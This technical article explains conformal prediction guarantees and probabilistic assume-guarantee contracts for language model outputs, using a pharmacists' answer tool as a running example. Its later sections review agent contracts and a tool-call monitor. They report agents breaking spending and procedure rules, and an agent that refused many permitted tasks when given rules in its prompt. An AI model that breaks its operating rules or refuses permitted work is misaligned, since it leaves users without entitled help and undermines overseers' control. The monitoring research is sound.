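# Probabilistic contracts and conformal prediction guarantees for language model outputs

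## What a statistical guarantee on a model's output means

A probabilistic contract specifies what a software component may assume about its inputs and the minimum probability that its output will meet a stated condition when that assumption holds. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can supply this probability. It requires a trained model, several hundred labelled examples that the model was not trained on, and a fairly weak assumption about how those examples relate to later cases. It requires no assumptions about how the model works internally. This makes it attractive for large language models, which generate text one word or word fragment at a time, because they can produce fluent false statements and nobody can work out their error rate from their construction.

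The 90% in a guarantee such as "90% of these answer sets contain a correct answer" could mean three different things. Suppose a firm attaches that sentence to a tool that gives pharmacists a short list of candidate answers to each question. The 90% could be the share of lists containing a correct answer among all the lists this one installed tool will ever return. It could also be an average over many such tools, which different firms have set up by the same method with different example data, so that some do better than 90% and some worse. A pharmacist looking at a single list will probably read it as the chance that this list contains the right answer. These numbers can differ a good deal, and the basic theorem of conformal prediction applies only to the average over tools and questions together.

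### Contracts without exceptions

The older form of contract has no probability in it and comes from the engineering of embedded systems. Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, set it out with aerospace and car companies in mind, which buy whole subsystems from suppliers and tend to discover design errors late, when they put the parts together. A contract is a pair (A, G). A is the assumption and G is the guarantee, and both are sets of runs, where a run is a complete history of the component's inputs and outputs. The component itself, M, is also a set of runs: everything it might do. It satisfies the contract when

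M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that every run of the component that the assumption allows lies in the guarantee. Put the other way round, there must not be a single run in which the surroundings keep to A and the component still violates G. If the surroundings break A, the component owes nothing. For the pharmacists' tool, A might be "the question is in English and concerns a licensed medicine", and G "the list contains a correct answer".

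Sampled text rarely meets a promise of this sort because of how language models produce it. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, a review of conformal methods for these models by Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, describes the process. At each step, the model computes a number for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, a function called softmax turns the numbers into probabilities, and the program uses these to pick or sample the next token. Softmax exponentiates the numbers, so every token gets a probability above zero. Under plain sampling, every string of tokens up to the length limit is therefore a possible run, including the strings that name a fatal dose. This means M ∩ A is not contained in G unless G allows any text at all.

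Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness and leaves one output per question. Someone must still show that this output is right for every question that A allows, and nobody can list those questions. Guarantees about format are easier to make. A program can block every token that would break the format, which ensures that the output is always a valid date but not that it is the right one.

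Delahaye and Caillaud then relax the contract so that, for instance, only 90% of runs must satisfy it. For a language model, the percentage of runs that satisfy the contract is hard to find because nobody knows the distribution of pharmacists' questions or of the model's mistakes on them.

### Exchangeability

Conformal prediction computes a threshold from a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. These examples are informative about a new case only if it resembles them in some way. The required resemblance is called exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the examples and the new case doesn't depend on their order.

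If a dealer shuffles a deck of 52 cards and deals five face down in a row, each card has a 4 in 52 chance of being an ace. The five cards are exchangeable, because swapping any of them before turning them over changes no probabilities. They are not independent, because if the first four are aces, the fifth cannot be one. To get independent cards, the dealer would have to put each card back and reshuffle before drawing the next.

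*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) starts from the general definition of exchangeability. Random variables Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Each variable then has the same distribution, but the variables may be dependent. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable, so exchangeability is the weaker condition. If a hospital picks 500 questions at random from a log of 5,000, has experts label them, and then applies the tool to another question from the same log, its data are exchangeable.

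Exchangeable questions can depend on each other much more strongly than cards in a deck do. Suppose that somebody tosses a coin to decide whether to draw all the questions from weekdays or all of them from weekends. One can then infer a lot about the second question from the first, but the questions are still exchangeable because every ordering of them is equally likely. They are not exchangeable if the calibration questions date from January and the new one from June, after a new medicine has come on the market, because a reader could guess from the content which question came last.

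Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, call the exchangeability assumption unrealistic for many language tasks, because a model generates each token conditionally on the tokens before it. This is true of tokens, but most of the work they survey avoids the problem by treating a whole question together with its answers as one example. The words inside an example may then depend on each other in any way, and only the examples have to be exchangeable. Methods that calibrate token by token cannot avoid the problem this way.

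### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from 1998 onwards, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published the first book on it in 2005. Researchers began applying it to large language models in 2023. Ashby and colleagues found no earlier studies, and counted 106 by early 2026.

The original version of conformal prediction retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is infeasible for a model that takes months to train. Nearly everyone instead uses split conformal prediction, which trains the model once and keeps separate data for calibration. The user chooses a target error α, the largest acceptable error rate.

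1. Fix a score, a number for each pair of question and candidate answer that is high when the answer looks wrong. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to the candidate.
2. For each of the n calibration questions, compute the score of its correct answer.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
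4. For a new question, return every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

If n = 99 and α = 0.1, then (n+1)(1−α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the tool returns every candidate to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.18. The list has one entry if the model gives one answer a probability of 0.95, and two if it gives four answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08.

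The proof that the list contains the correct answer often enough only requires counting ranks. For simplicity, suppose each question has exactly one correct answer, which is among the candidates. The correct answer to the new question also has a score, although we don't yet know which candidate's score it is. Together with the calibration scores, this makes n + 1 scores. If the n + 1 cases are exchangeable, so are their scores, because the same fixed function produces all of them. Assume for now that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1).

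When it does, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it. It therefore cannot exceed the k-th smallest calibration score, which is the threshold, and the tool returns the correct answer. When it stands further back, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and the tool leaves the correct answer out. The probability that the set contains the correct answer, which statisticians call the coverage, is thus exactly k/(n+1). Since k comes from rounding up,

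1 − α ≤ k/(n+1) < 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the general bounds put the average coverage between 90% and 91%, and the exact value is 90/100, or 90%. With n = 100, the threshold is the 91st smallest score and the coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%.

The "+1" in the formula makes little difference when n is large, but it matters when n is small. For a 90% target with 100 calibration examples, simply taking the 90th smallest score would give coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. With ten examples, the same shortcut takes the ninth smallest score and gives 9/11, about 82%, whereas the correct rule takes the largest of the ten. With eight examples, k would be 9, and because there is no ninth score, the rule is to return every candidate. A target error of 1% needs at least 99 examples before the method can exclude any candidates.

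Ties between scores can only raise the coverage, so the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. Ties are common when the score is coarse. For example, the share of ten sampled answers that disagree with the candidate can take only eleven values. In the extreme case where all scores are equal, the tool returns the full list every time and coverage is 100%.

The argument did not require the model to be good or the score to be accurate. This is the method's strength, but it also means that a coverage figure is not very informative on its own. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) considers a score that is random noise. The sets then consist of randomly chosen candidates, enough of them to reach the target coverage. On questions with four options and α = 0.1, such a tool would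 keep each option nine times in ten and return 3.6 options on average, and its guarantee would still be valid. A program that ignores the question and returns the complete list nine times in ten and an empty one otherwise also has 90% coverage. Anyone judging a guarantee therefore has to look at the size of the sets as well.

The argument does require a score that was fixed without looking at the calibration examples. If the model has trained on them, it will probably give their correct answers unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low, and the new case will not be exchangeable with the old ones. In a subtler version of the mistake, from an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an analyst picks whichever of two models has the smaller error on the calibration set, then calibrates it on that same set. The choice used the calibration examples but not the new case, so the symmetry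 between them is lost and the theorem no longer applies.

### How much one calibration set can mislead

The rank argument treats the calibration set and the new question as parts of one random draw, but a firm collects its calibration set once, computes one threshold, and uses it for months. The tool's coverage is then the share of all future questions whose correct answer scores at or below that threshold. If the calibration set happens to contain too many easy questions, the threshold will be too low and coverage will be below 90%.

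The exact distribution of this coverage is known, a result that Angelopoulos and Bates credit to Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, then the percentiles of the n calibration scores in the whole population of scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The tool's coverage is the k-th smallest of these percentiles, so it follows a Beta distribution, a standard family on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters k and n + 1 − k.

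For n = 99 and α = 0.1, the true coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets of this size therefore yield a tool whose true coverage is below 90%, and about 6% yield one below 85%. With n = 999, the distribution is Beta(900, 100), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 1 point. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend roughly 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes because the coverage will then typically lie between 88% and 92%.

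The textbook also gives a simpler upper bound, exp(−2nΔ²), on the chance of falling more than Δ below the target. For 99 examples and a shortfall of 5 points, the bound is 61% while the exact figure is 6%, so the Beta distribution is a much better choice for small calibration sets.

A buyer who tests the tool sees even more variation, because the test questions are a sample too. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that, for a batch of any size, the number of sets that contain the correct answer follows an exact Beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the batch. With 99 calibration examples and 100 test questions, the standard deviation of the observed coverage is about 4 points. A hospital that finds the correct answer in 84 of 100 sets has some reason to ask questions, but this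 result does not show that the firm's promise was false.

### Three readings of 90%

The plain theorem gives a marginal guarantee, one that holds on average over all inputs and, in the version above, over calibration sets as well:

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee requires only exchangeability. It is reasonable for someone who sets up many tools or often recalibrates with fresh examples, since good and bad luck will roughly cancel out.

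A hospital that buys a single tool would rather have a statement about the calibration set that the firm actually used. No method can make such a statement with certainty, because any calibration set might be a freak. The firm can, however, choose a second number δ, the failure probability of the calibration, and promise that

P(the set contains the correct answer, given this calibration set) ≥ 1 − α

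with confidence 1 − δ, meaning that at most a share δ of calibration sets would yield a tool that misses the target. The method stays the same and the threshold moves up. With 99 examples and α = δ = 0.1, the Beta distribution requires the 94th smallest score in place of the 90th, and the average coverage rises to 94%. With 999 examples it requires the 912th in place of the 900th, and the average rises only to 91.2%. The hospital pays for the confidence in longer lists, and a larger calibration set makes it cheaper.

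This guarantee also requires a stronger assumption about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove it for independent draws from one distribution and warn that exchangeability is not enough. For example, suppose a fixed pool holds exactly 100 cases and 99 of them go into the calibration set. Those 99 determine which case remains, so the coverage given that calibration set is either 0 or 100%, even though it averages 90% over all the ways to shuffle the pool.

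The pharmacist's reading is the most demanding:

P(the set contains the correct answer, given this question) ≥ 1 − α, for every question.

Neither of the other guarantees implies it. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with prediction sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B. Overall coverage is the promised 90%. In the pharmacy, A could be questions about adults and B questions about children. A larger calibration set would not fix this, because more examples only make the overall figure of 90% more precise. If there are a few known groups with enough examples in each, the firm can compute a separate threshold for each group and promise 90% coverage in all of them. But where inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual question under every possible distribution of the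 data without returning sets too large to be useful.

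## Writing a probabilistic contract for one component

A promise that 90% of runs will satisfy a contract is incomplete unless it specifies the population of runs. Delahaye and Caillaud specify it by assigning a probability distribution to the component's inputs.

### Random inputs and open inputs

Their definition sorts a component's variables by what sets them. The component sets its outputs, such as the list that the pharmacists' tool returns. Its surroundings set the inputs, which the contract's writer divides into random and open inputs. For the random inputs, the contract includes a distribution P over histories, where a history is the whole sequence of values those inputs take during a run. The open inputs have no distribution, and the component has to handle any values they take.

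Suppose the random inputs take the history ω. The component may still have many possible runs, because the open inputs can vary. The history counts as a success only if every one of those runs satisfies the underlying contract (A, G). The component M satisfies the probabilistic contract at level β if the successful histories have a total probability of at least β:

P({ω : every run of M with history ω lies in G or outside A}) ≥ β.

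The worst case applies separately to each history, which makes the definition stricter than it may look. For example, suppose a pharmacist can type each of ten equally likely questions in full sentences or in shorthand, and the contract leaves the wording open. The tool fails only on question 1 in full sentences and on question 2 in shorthand. A tester who uses only one of the wordings measures 90%, but the level is 80%, because two of the ten questions have a wording on which the tool fails. Delahaye and Caillaud considered a laxer rule, under which a history would count if some choice of the open inputs kept the component within its guarantee. They rejected it because a firm that reuses a component wants it to behave safely whatever the user asks.

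Components in this theory have no randomness of their own, so to fit a language model into it, the drafter has to declare the random numbers used in sampling as random inputs. Otherwise, the worst case includes every string of tokens the model could produce, and the level drops to about zero. *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design* (Gössler, Xu and Girault, 2012) instead puts probabilities into the component's own transitions, for instance to represent internal choice or reliability.

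A buyer has good reasons to write the distribution of questions, P, into the contract. Suppose the tool succeeds on 95% of questions about adults and 60% of questions about children. Its level is 91.5% in a general hospital where one question in ten concerns a child, but 63.5% in a children's hospital where nine in ten do. A supplier who could choose P would choose the general hospital, and buyers couldn't compare the levels of two suppliers who each chose their own P. In Delahaye and Caillaud's scheme, the buyer states the distribution and asks whether the supplier can build something that keeps the contract on, say, 90% of runs. A score on a public benchmark is also a level, with the benchmark's questions as P, so it carries over to a hospital only as far as the hospital's questions resemble the benchmark's.

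### Refinement

Buyers often need to know whether a component built for one contract also satisfies another. Without probabilities, it does if the first contract refines the second, meaning that the first assumes less and guarantees more. Delahaye and Caillaud add a level γ to refinement, which measures how much of the first contract's guarantee lies inside the second's. If the two contracts agree on the distribution of the random inputs they share, a component that satisfies the first at level β satisfies the second at level β·γ.

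In one example, a system's designers assume that a certain fault never occurs and later discover that it can. They can account for the fault without going back to their suppliers. They compute γ, the probability that the system stays out of the bad state given that it satisfied the old contract, and multiply the old contract's probability by γ.

In the pharmacy example, the old contract might assume an up-to-date reference database, and the firm might have met it at a level of 98%. The hospital then learns that the database is out of date for 10% of questions, and that half of the lists for those questions contain no correct answer. That adds 5 points of failure to the original 2, so 93% of all lists contain a correct answer. Here β is 98% and γ is 93/98, or about 95%, so their product is 93%. The multiplication works because γ is measured only over the histories on which the tool met the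 old contract. If γ were instead the share of all histories on which the old guarantee implies the new one, the two kinds of failure could fall on different histories, and the guaranteed level would be only β + γ − 1.

### Runs that break the assumption

The old contract in this example had a level of 98% even though 7% of all lists were wrong. It counted every question with an out-of-date database as a success. This follows from the words "or outside A" in the definition, under which the contract reads as an implication: if A holds, then G holds. An implication is true whenever its first half is false. When the assumption concerns the random inputs, the level is therefore

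P(not A) + P(A) · P(G given A) = 1 − P(A) · (1 − P(G given A)).

If the assumption holds for 10% of questions and the tool succeeds on half of those, the contract's level is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, even though the tool fails on half the questions the buyer needs it for. A tool that failed on all of those questions would still reach 90%.

The supplier can also raise the level by narrowing the assumption, without changing the tool. The table below gives the lowest success rate the tool can have when the assumption holds and still meet a level of 95%.

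| Share of cases in which the assumption holds | Lowest possible P(G given A) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 0% |

Most buyers want the conditional reading, P(G given A) ≥ β. The simplest way to get it within the 2008 definition is to let P describe only the cases that satisfy A, so that P(A) = 1 and the two readings agree. The inflation also disappears if the assumption concerns only open inputs, because the worst case then ranges over all the values that satisfy A, and a single failure among them makes the history count as a failure.

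The conditional reading needs more data, because a log of 1,000 questions with 100 in scope provides only 100 useful examples. It also breaks the rule that a component may always take on an easier contract. Narrowing the assumption can never lower the level under the implication reading, but it can under the conditional reading. For example, a marginal guarantee of 90% over all questions does not carry over to a contract whose assumption is "the question concerns a child". The conditional reading still seems clearly better for a buyer, because the implication reading preserves refinement only by counting cases outside the assumption as successes, and those cases don't matter to the buyer.

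### Contracts for physical systems

Engineers of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery, put the probability in other places. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, put it inside the assumption and the guarantee. They build both from chance constraints, which are statements such as "the temperature is in the comfortable range with probability at least 80%". A given system either satisfies a chance constraint or doesn't, so the contract as a whole has no probability level of its own.

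In one of their examples, a system has two state variables and receives normally distributed random disturbances. The assumption is that the first variable starts between 1 and 2. The guarantee is that the probability of it being at or below 1 two steps later is less than 0.7. This contract is also an implication, so it holds trivially if the variable starts at 5. But the probability bound must hold for every start between 1 and 2. It isn't averaged over starting values, so starts outside the range can't offset failures inside it.

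Hampus and Nyberg have developed a line of contracts for requirements on rare events. Their example is a specification that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours must be below 0.05. In a 2024 paper, they write such a specification as P<p(A, G), with a timed automaton (a state machine with clocks) to recognise each of A and G. In this notation, p could be a share of all runs or only of those within A, so anyone who signs such a contract should find out which is meant. Their *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* generalises the approach to continuous time and arbitrary probability measures, adds rules for proving that several component contracts together yield a system contract, and applies them to automatic emergency braking. Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues (2025) also pursue probabilistic contracts for systems of this kind in *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent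 Cyber-Physical Systems*.

These theories define precisely what a contract means, but a proof in any of them needs a mathematical description of the component's behaviour. Li and colleagues can turn their chance constraint into an ordinary inequality because they have the system's equations and the distribution of the noise, whereas nobody has such equations for a language model's mistakes about medicines.

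### Agent Behavioral Contracts

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts contracts to agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. These contracts have four kinds of clause. Preconditions must hold at the start of a session. Invariants restrict the agent's states, and governance rules restrict its actions, for example by limiting how much it may spend. Recovery mechanisms are corrective actions, such as a new prompt that lists the rules the agent has just broken. Invariants and governance rules can be hard, meaning a single violation breaks the contract, or soft, meaning the agent may violate them temporarily.

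An agent satisfies the contract with parameters (p, δ, k) over a session of fixed length if two statements hold, each with probability at least p given that the preconditions hold:

- the agent keeps all hard rules at every step;
- whenever the share of soft rules that the agent keeps falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

Here k is the deadline for recovery, in steps, and this δ is a tolerance, unrelated to the failure probability of a calibration. The definition uses the conditional reading, which avoids the problem above, but it does not limit how often the agent may lapse. With k = 1, an agent can fall short on soft rules at every other step and still satisfy the contract, provided it ends the session in compliance. The contract format also has no field for the distribution of tasks, so two people could get different values of p from different tasks and both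 be right.

Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99, independently of other steps. The probability that it complies at all 100 of 100 steps is 37%. If recovery succeeds after 95% of violations, the probability that no violation goes unrepaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. The agent still breaks its rules as often as before, so recovery helps only where a violation can be repaired. The agent can apologize for a rude reply, but it may not be able to get back a payment sent to the wrong account.

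The main theorem concerns drift, a measure D of how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from a reference mix. Bhardwaj assumes that D follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a quantity that noise pushes about while a force pulls it back towards a fixed level:

dD = (a − gD) dt + s dW.

Here a is the rate of natural drift, g the strength of the correction and s the size of the random shocks dW. In the long run, D has a mean of a/g and a variance of s²/(2g), and large excursions are exponentially unlikely. These results are correct for the equation, but Bhardwaj's data give mixed support to the assumption that agents follow it. In sessions of 12 turns with four models, drift stayed level for the first half and rose in the second. For GPT-5.2 it was about 0.08 up to turn 8 and reached 0.17 by turn 12. Under the equation, average drift would change fastest at the start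 and then level off. Bhardwaj treats the results as confirmation because drift stayed below a preset alarm threshold, but 12 turns seem too few to tell whether drift was levelling off or still rising slowly.

The paper's main numbers come from separate tests. The 200 scenarios are synthetic records of five to eight steps each, with no live model. The checking software found every violation annotated in the records, which shows that it implements the contract language correctly. The 1,980 sessions are live conversations. The central comparison uses 420 of them, in which seven models from six vendors acted as a financial adviser. Half of these sessions had the contract's rules in the prompt and a monitor running, and the other half had neither. GPT-4o-mini judged compliance in both halves.

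According to the abstract, contracted agents detect 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that uncontracted agents "miss entirely". The uncontracted agents had no detector, so they could not have detected any. When Bhardwaj later ran their transcripts through the same evaluator, it found only 0.00 to 0.30 soft violations per session. Average soft compliance was 98% without a contract and 83% with one. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, arguing that contracts make violations visible. But running the transcripts through the evaluator should have made the uncontracted agents' violations visible too. Taken at face value, the figures mean that agents broke the soft rules far more often when they had been shown those rules.

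Violations may also have been counted differently in the contracted and uncontracted sessions. In the contracted sessions, the reported violations and compliance rates are consistent with an agent breaking about one of six soft rules on each turn. By the same arithmetic, Grok-4 Fast's uncontracted sessions, with 93.9% compliance, should contain about 2.2 violations each, but the reported number is 0.17. Either way, the result is not evidence that the monitor uncovers violations that would otherwise stay hidden.

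The comparison of hard rules is more informative. Compliance rose from 84% to 88% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91% to 95% for Claude Opus 4.6, with no significant change for the other five models. These percentages are average shares of rules kept, so they don't measure p, the probability of keeping all the rules for a whole session. Claude Opus 4.6 still averaged 1.9 hard violations per contracted session. Bhardwaj works at the consulting firm Accenture and has a patent pending on the system. The paper omits implementation details because of the pending patent. Independent replication would therefore be more useful than usual.

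### Checking every tool call

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a system, ContrAgent, whose contracts contain no probabilities. ContrAgent watches the calls that an agent makes to its tools and checks them against rules about their order, content and number. A rule might require an approval before any refund and cap the refund at $42. If the agent tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before it takes effect. It compiles each rule into a small state machine and checks calls without using a model, so the same record of calls always gets the same verdict.

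The assumption in such a contract covers what the agent does not control, such as tool results, user input and permissions. At each moment the checker reports that the assumption has permanently failed, that the guarantee has permanently failed, or that neither has happened. Sessions with a broken assumption are therefore counted separately from successes, which avoids the drafting trap. This works because the assumptions concern events that a program can observe in a single session.

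Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. The unguarded agent completed 91% of the permitted tasks and refrained from 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% and refrained from 98%. With the rules in the prompt instead, it refrained from 94% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of the permitted ones, because it refused many of them.

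The verdicts are exact, but the contracts do not cover every violation. They caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded runs that broke a procedure, and the authors attribute nearly all the misses to rules that the contracts did not contain. ContrAgent also cannot judge whether a sentence about a medicine is true, because its rules refer only to what the tool calls expose. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and the system grew out of that company's open-source software.

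### A conformal guarantee as a contract

When a contract covers whether an answer is true, its probability level has to come from labelled examples, and conformal prediction is one way to get it. The result can be written as a contract, here for the pharmacists' tool with a target error of 10%.

| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| Component | A fixed model version, prompt, sampling method, score and threshold rule |
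| Scope | English questions about licensed medicines, as decided by a fixed program |
| Calibration set | 999 in-scope questions, drawn at random from the hospital's log for January to March |
| Judge | Two pharmacists, who decide by a written standard whether an answer is correct |
| Assumption | The 999 examples and the new in-scope question are exchangeable |
| Guarantee | The list contains a correct answer with probability at least 90%, on average over calibration sets and questions |

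If the promise is about the one threshold that the hospital receives, the last two clauses change to independent draws and coverage with confidence 1 − δ. The guarantee can also bound a risk, which is the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1. For example, if the loss is the share of listed answers that are wrong, the guarantee is that E[loss] ≤ α. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that meets this bound.

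The contract assumes that the new question comes from the same process as the 999 calibration examples, without specifying that process's distribution P. It therefore needs to identify the calibration set by name and date. If it said only "calibrated on representative data", the buyer would not know which population the 90% applies to.

The scope clause can reintroduce the implication reading if out-of-scope questions count as successes during calibration. Suppose a firm calibrates for a 95% target on 1,000 logged questions, of which only 100 are in scope, and gives the other 900 the lowest possible score as automatic successes. The rule sets the threshold at the 951st smallest score, which is the 51st smallest of the 100 in-scope scores. The lists then contain a correct answer for only about half of the in-scope questions. The firm can avoid this by applying the scope program before calibration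 and again in use. Because the program is fixed and applied in the same way to old and new questions, the questions that pass it are still exchangeable with each other, and the 95% then applies to them alone.

Exchangeability is an unusual assumption for a contract. A program can read a question and decide whether it is in English, but not whether it is exchangeable with the calibration set, because exchangeability is a property of the joint distribution of all the cases. A question about an unfamiliar medicine may be a sign that the stream has changed, or it may be a rare draw from the same stream. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, who work on verifying probabilistic systems in parts, use a form of contract that suits this assumption better, in which any system that contains the component and satisfies A also satisfies G. Here the "system" includes the hospital, its patients and the way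 the firm collected its examples.

The assumption therefore holds or fails for all the questions together, unlike the assumption that a question is in English, which can hold for some and fail for others. If it is false, the theorem guarantees nothing about any question, even one that looks just like the calibration examples, although the tool may still work well. Evidence against it can come only from monitoring many cases together once the tool is in use. No such cases exist when the contract is signed, so the hospital has to rely on what it can find out about how the firm drew the 999 questions and how later ones are likely to arise.

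## Setting the threshold for answering or abstaining

The pharmacists' tool has so far returned a list. A simpler version returns one answer or none. It scores the model's answer and releases it if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise, it withholds the answer, which is called abstention, and passes the question to a person. As before, a high score means the answer looks wrong, so a lower threshold is stricter.

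### Two error rates

A firm that promises "at most 5% errors" for a tool that can abstain could mean 5% of all questions or 5% of the answers the tool releases. If the tool receives 1,000 questions and releases 200 answers, 40 of them wrong, the error rate is 4% over all questions and 20% among released answers.

The share of all questions that get a wrong answer can be low because the tool rarely answers. Suppose a model is wrong on 42% of questions and its score is random noise. A tool that releases a random 23.8% of the model's answers gives a wrong answer to 10% of all questions, because 0.238 × 0.42 = 0.10. But 42% of the answers it releases are wrong, and no threshold on that score can change this.

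*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applied risk control to the decision to reply "I don't know". Its score comes from sampling several answers to the same question and having the model judge how similar they are. In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that this guarantee covers the rate of wrong answers over all questions, including those the tool declines to answer. They argue that the rate among released answers is more useful, because anyone can see whether the tool has answered. That seems right for a pharmacist reading an answer, but a hospital that wants to limit how many wrong answers reach its wards each month may reasonably prefer the rate over all questions.

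### Conformal risk control

The rate over all questions is the easier one to control. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended split conformal prediction to any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Here the loss is 1 if the tool releases a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. For losses between 0 and 1, the rule is to choose the most permissive threshold for which

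(sum of the n calibration losses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 5%, the tool may release at most 4 of the wrong calibration answers. The analyst therefore sorts the scores of the wrong answers and sets the threshold at the fifth smallest, and the tool releases only answers that score below it. With 999 examples and the same target, the limit is 49 wrong answers.

If the analyst also knew the new case's loss at every threshold, they could choose the most permissive threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. This choice would not depend on the order of the cases. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. The analyst doesn't know the new loss, so the rule assumes it is 1, the highest possible value. This can make the threshold stricter but never more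 permissive, and a stricter threshold cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

The result is a marginal guarantee, E[loss] ≤ α. In one of the paper's experiments, a model outlined polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of polyp pixels that the outline missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the loss averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, and many individual splits exceeded the target.

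The left side of the rule equals 1/(n + 1) even if the tool releases no wrong calibration answers, so no threshold can pass unless α ≥ 1/(n + 1). This requires at least 99 calibration examples for a 1% target and 999 for a 0.1% target, the same minimum as for prediction sets. With fewer examples, the original rule falls back on the strictest setting, which here means withholding every answer. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues excludes these cases with the condition α − (1 − α)/n > 0, which rearranges to α > 1/(n + 1).

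The error rate among released answers does not fit this scheme, because a stricter threshold can raise it if the answers that drop out are mostly correct. One can still write the target as an expected loss by giving each released wrong answer a loss of 1 − α, each released correct answer a loss of −α, and each withheld answer a loss of 0. The error rate among released answers is then at most α exactly when the expected loss is at most zero. But withholding a correct answer raises its loss from −α to 0, and the proof requires that the loss never rise as the threshold gets stricter.

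Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule's expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. They suggest replacing each example's loss with the largest loss it has at the given threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but is useless for the error rate among released answers, because every released correct answer would count as 0 instead of −α. Nothing would then offset the errors, and no threshold could meet the target of zero.

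*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a milder one that adjusts only the average loss curve. The milder version produces lower estimates of the risk, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very large calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bounds how much dropping one example can change the fitted parameters. Statistical tests are a more direct way to control the error rate among released answers.

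### Confidence in a single threshold

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the stronger promise, that a hospital's own threshold meets the target with confidence 1 − δ, beyond coverage to other losses that never rise as the threshold gets stricter. For each threshold, the method computes an upper confidence bound, a number that lies above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. It then selects the most permissive threshold at which the bound is below α and stays below α for all stricter thresholds. As with coverage, the promise requires independent draws.

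This confidence means answering fewer questions. With 999 examples and a 5% target, conformal risk control allows 49 wrong calibration answers. At δ = 10%, an exact binomial bound allows 40, and Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound, allows only 16. The calibration set must also be larger. Even with no errors, the exact bound needs at least 230 examples to certify a 1% target, compared with 99 for conformal risk control. To avoid a threshold much stricter than necessary, Bates and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of about 1,000 examples for a 10% target, a few thousand for 1% and about 10,000 for 0.1%.

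*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops the condition on the loss, so it can control the error rate among released answers as well as the rate over all questions. For each candidate threshold, the analyst tries to reject the hypothesis that the true error rate exceeds α. The analyst looks only at the calibration answers that the threshold would release, and computes the probability of seeing that few errors or fewer if the true rate were α. Suppose a threshold releases 100 calibration answers and α is 5%. The probability of at most one error is 3.7%, and the probability of at most two is 11.8%, so at δ = 10% the threshold passes with one error but not with two.

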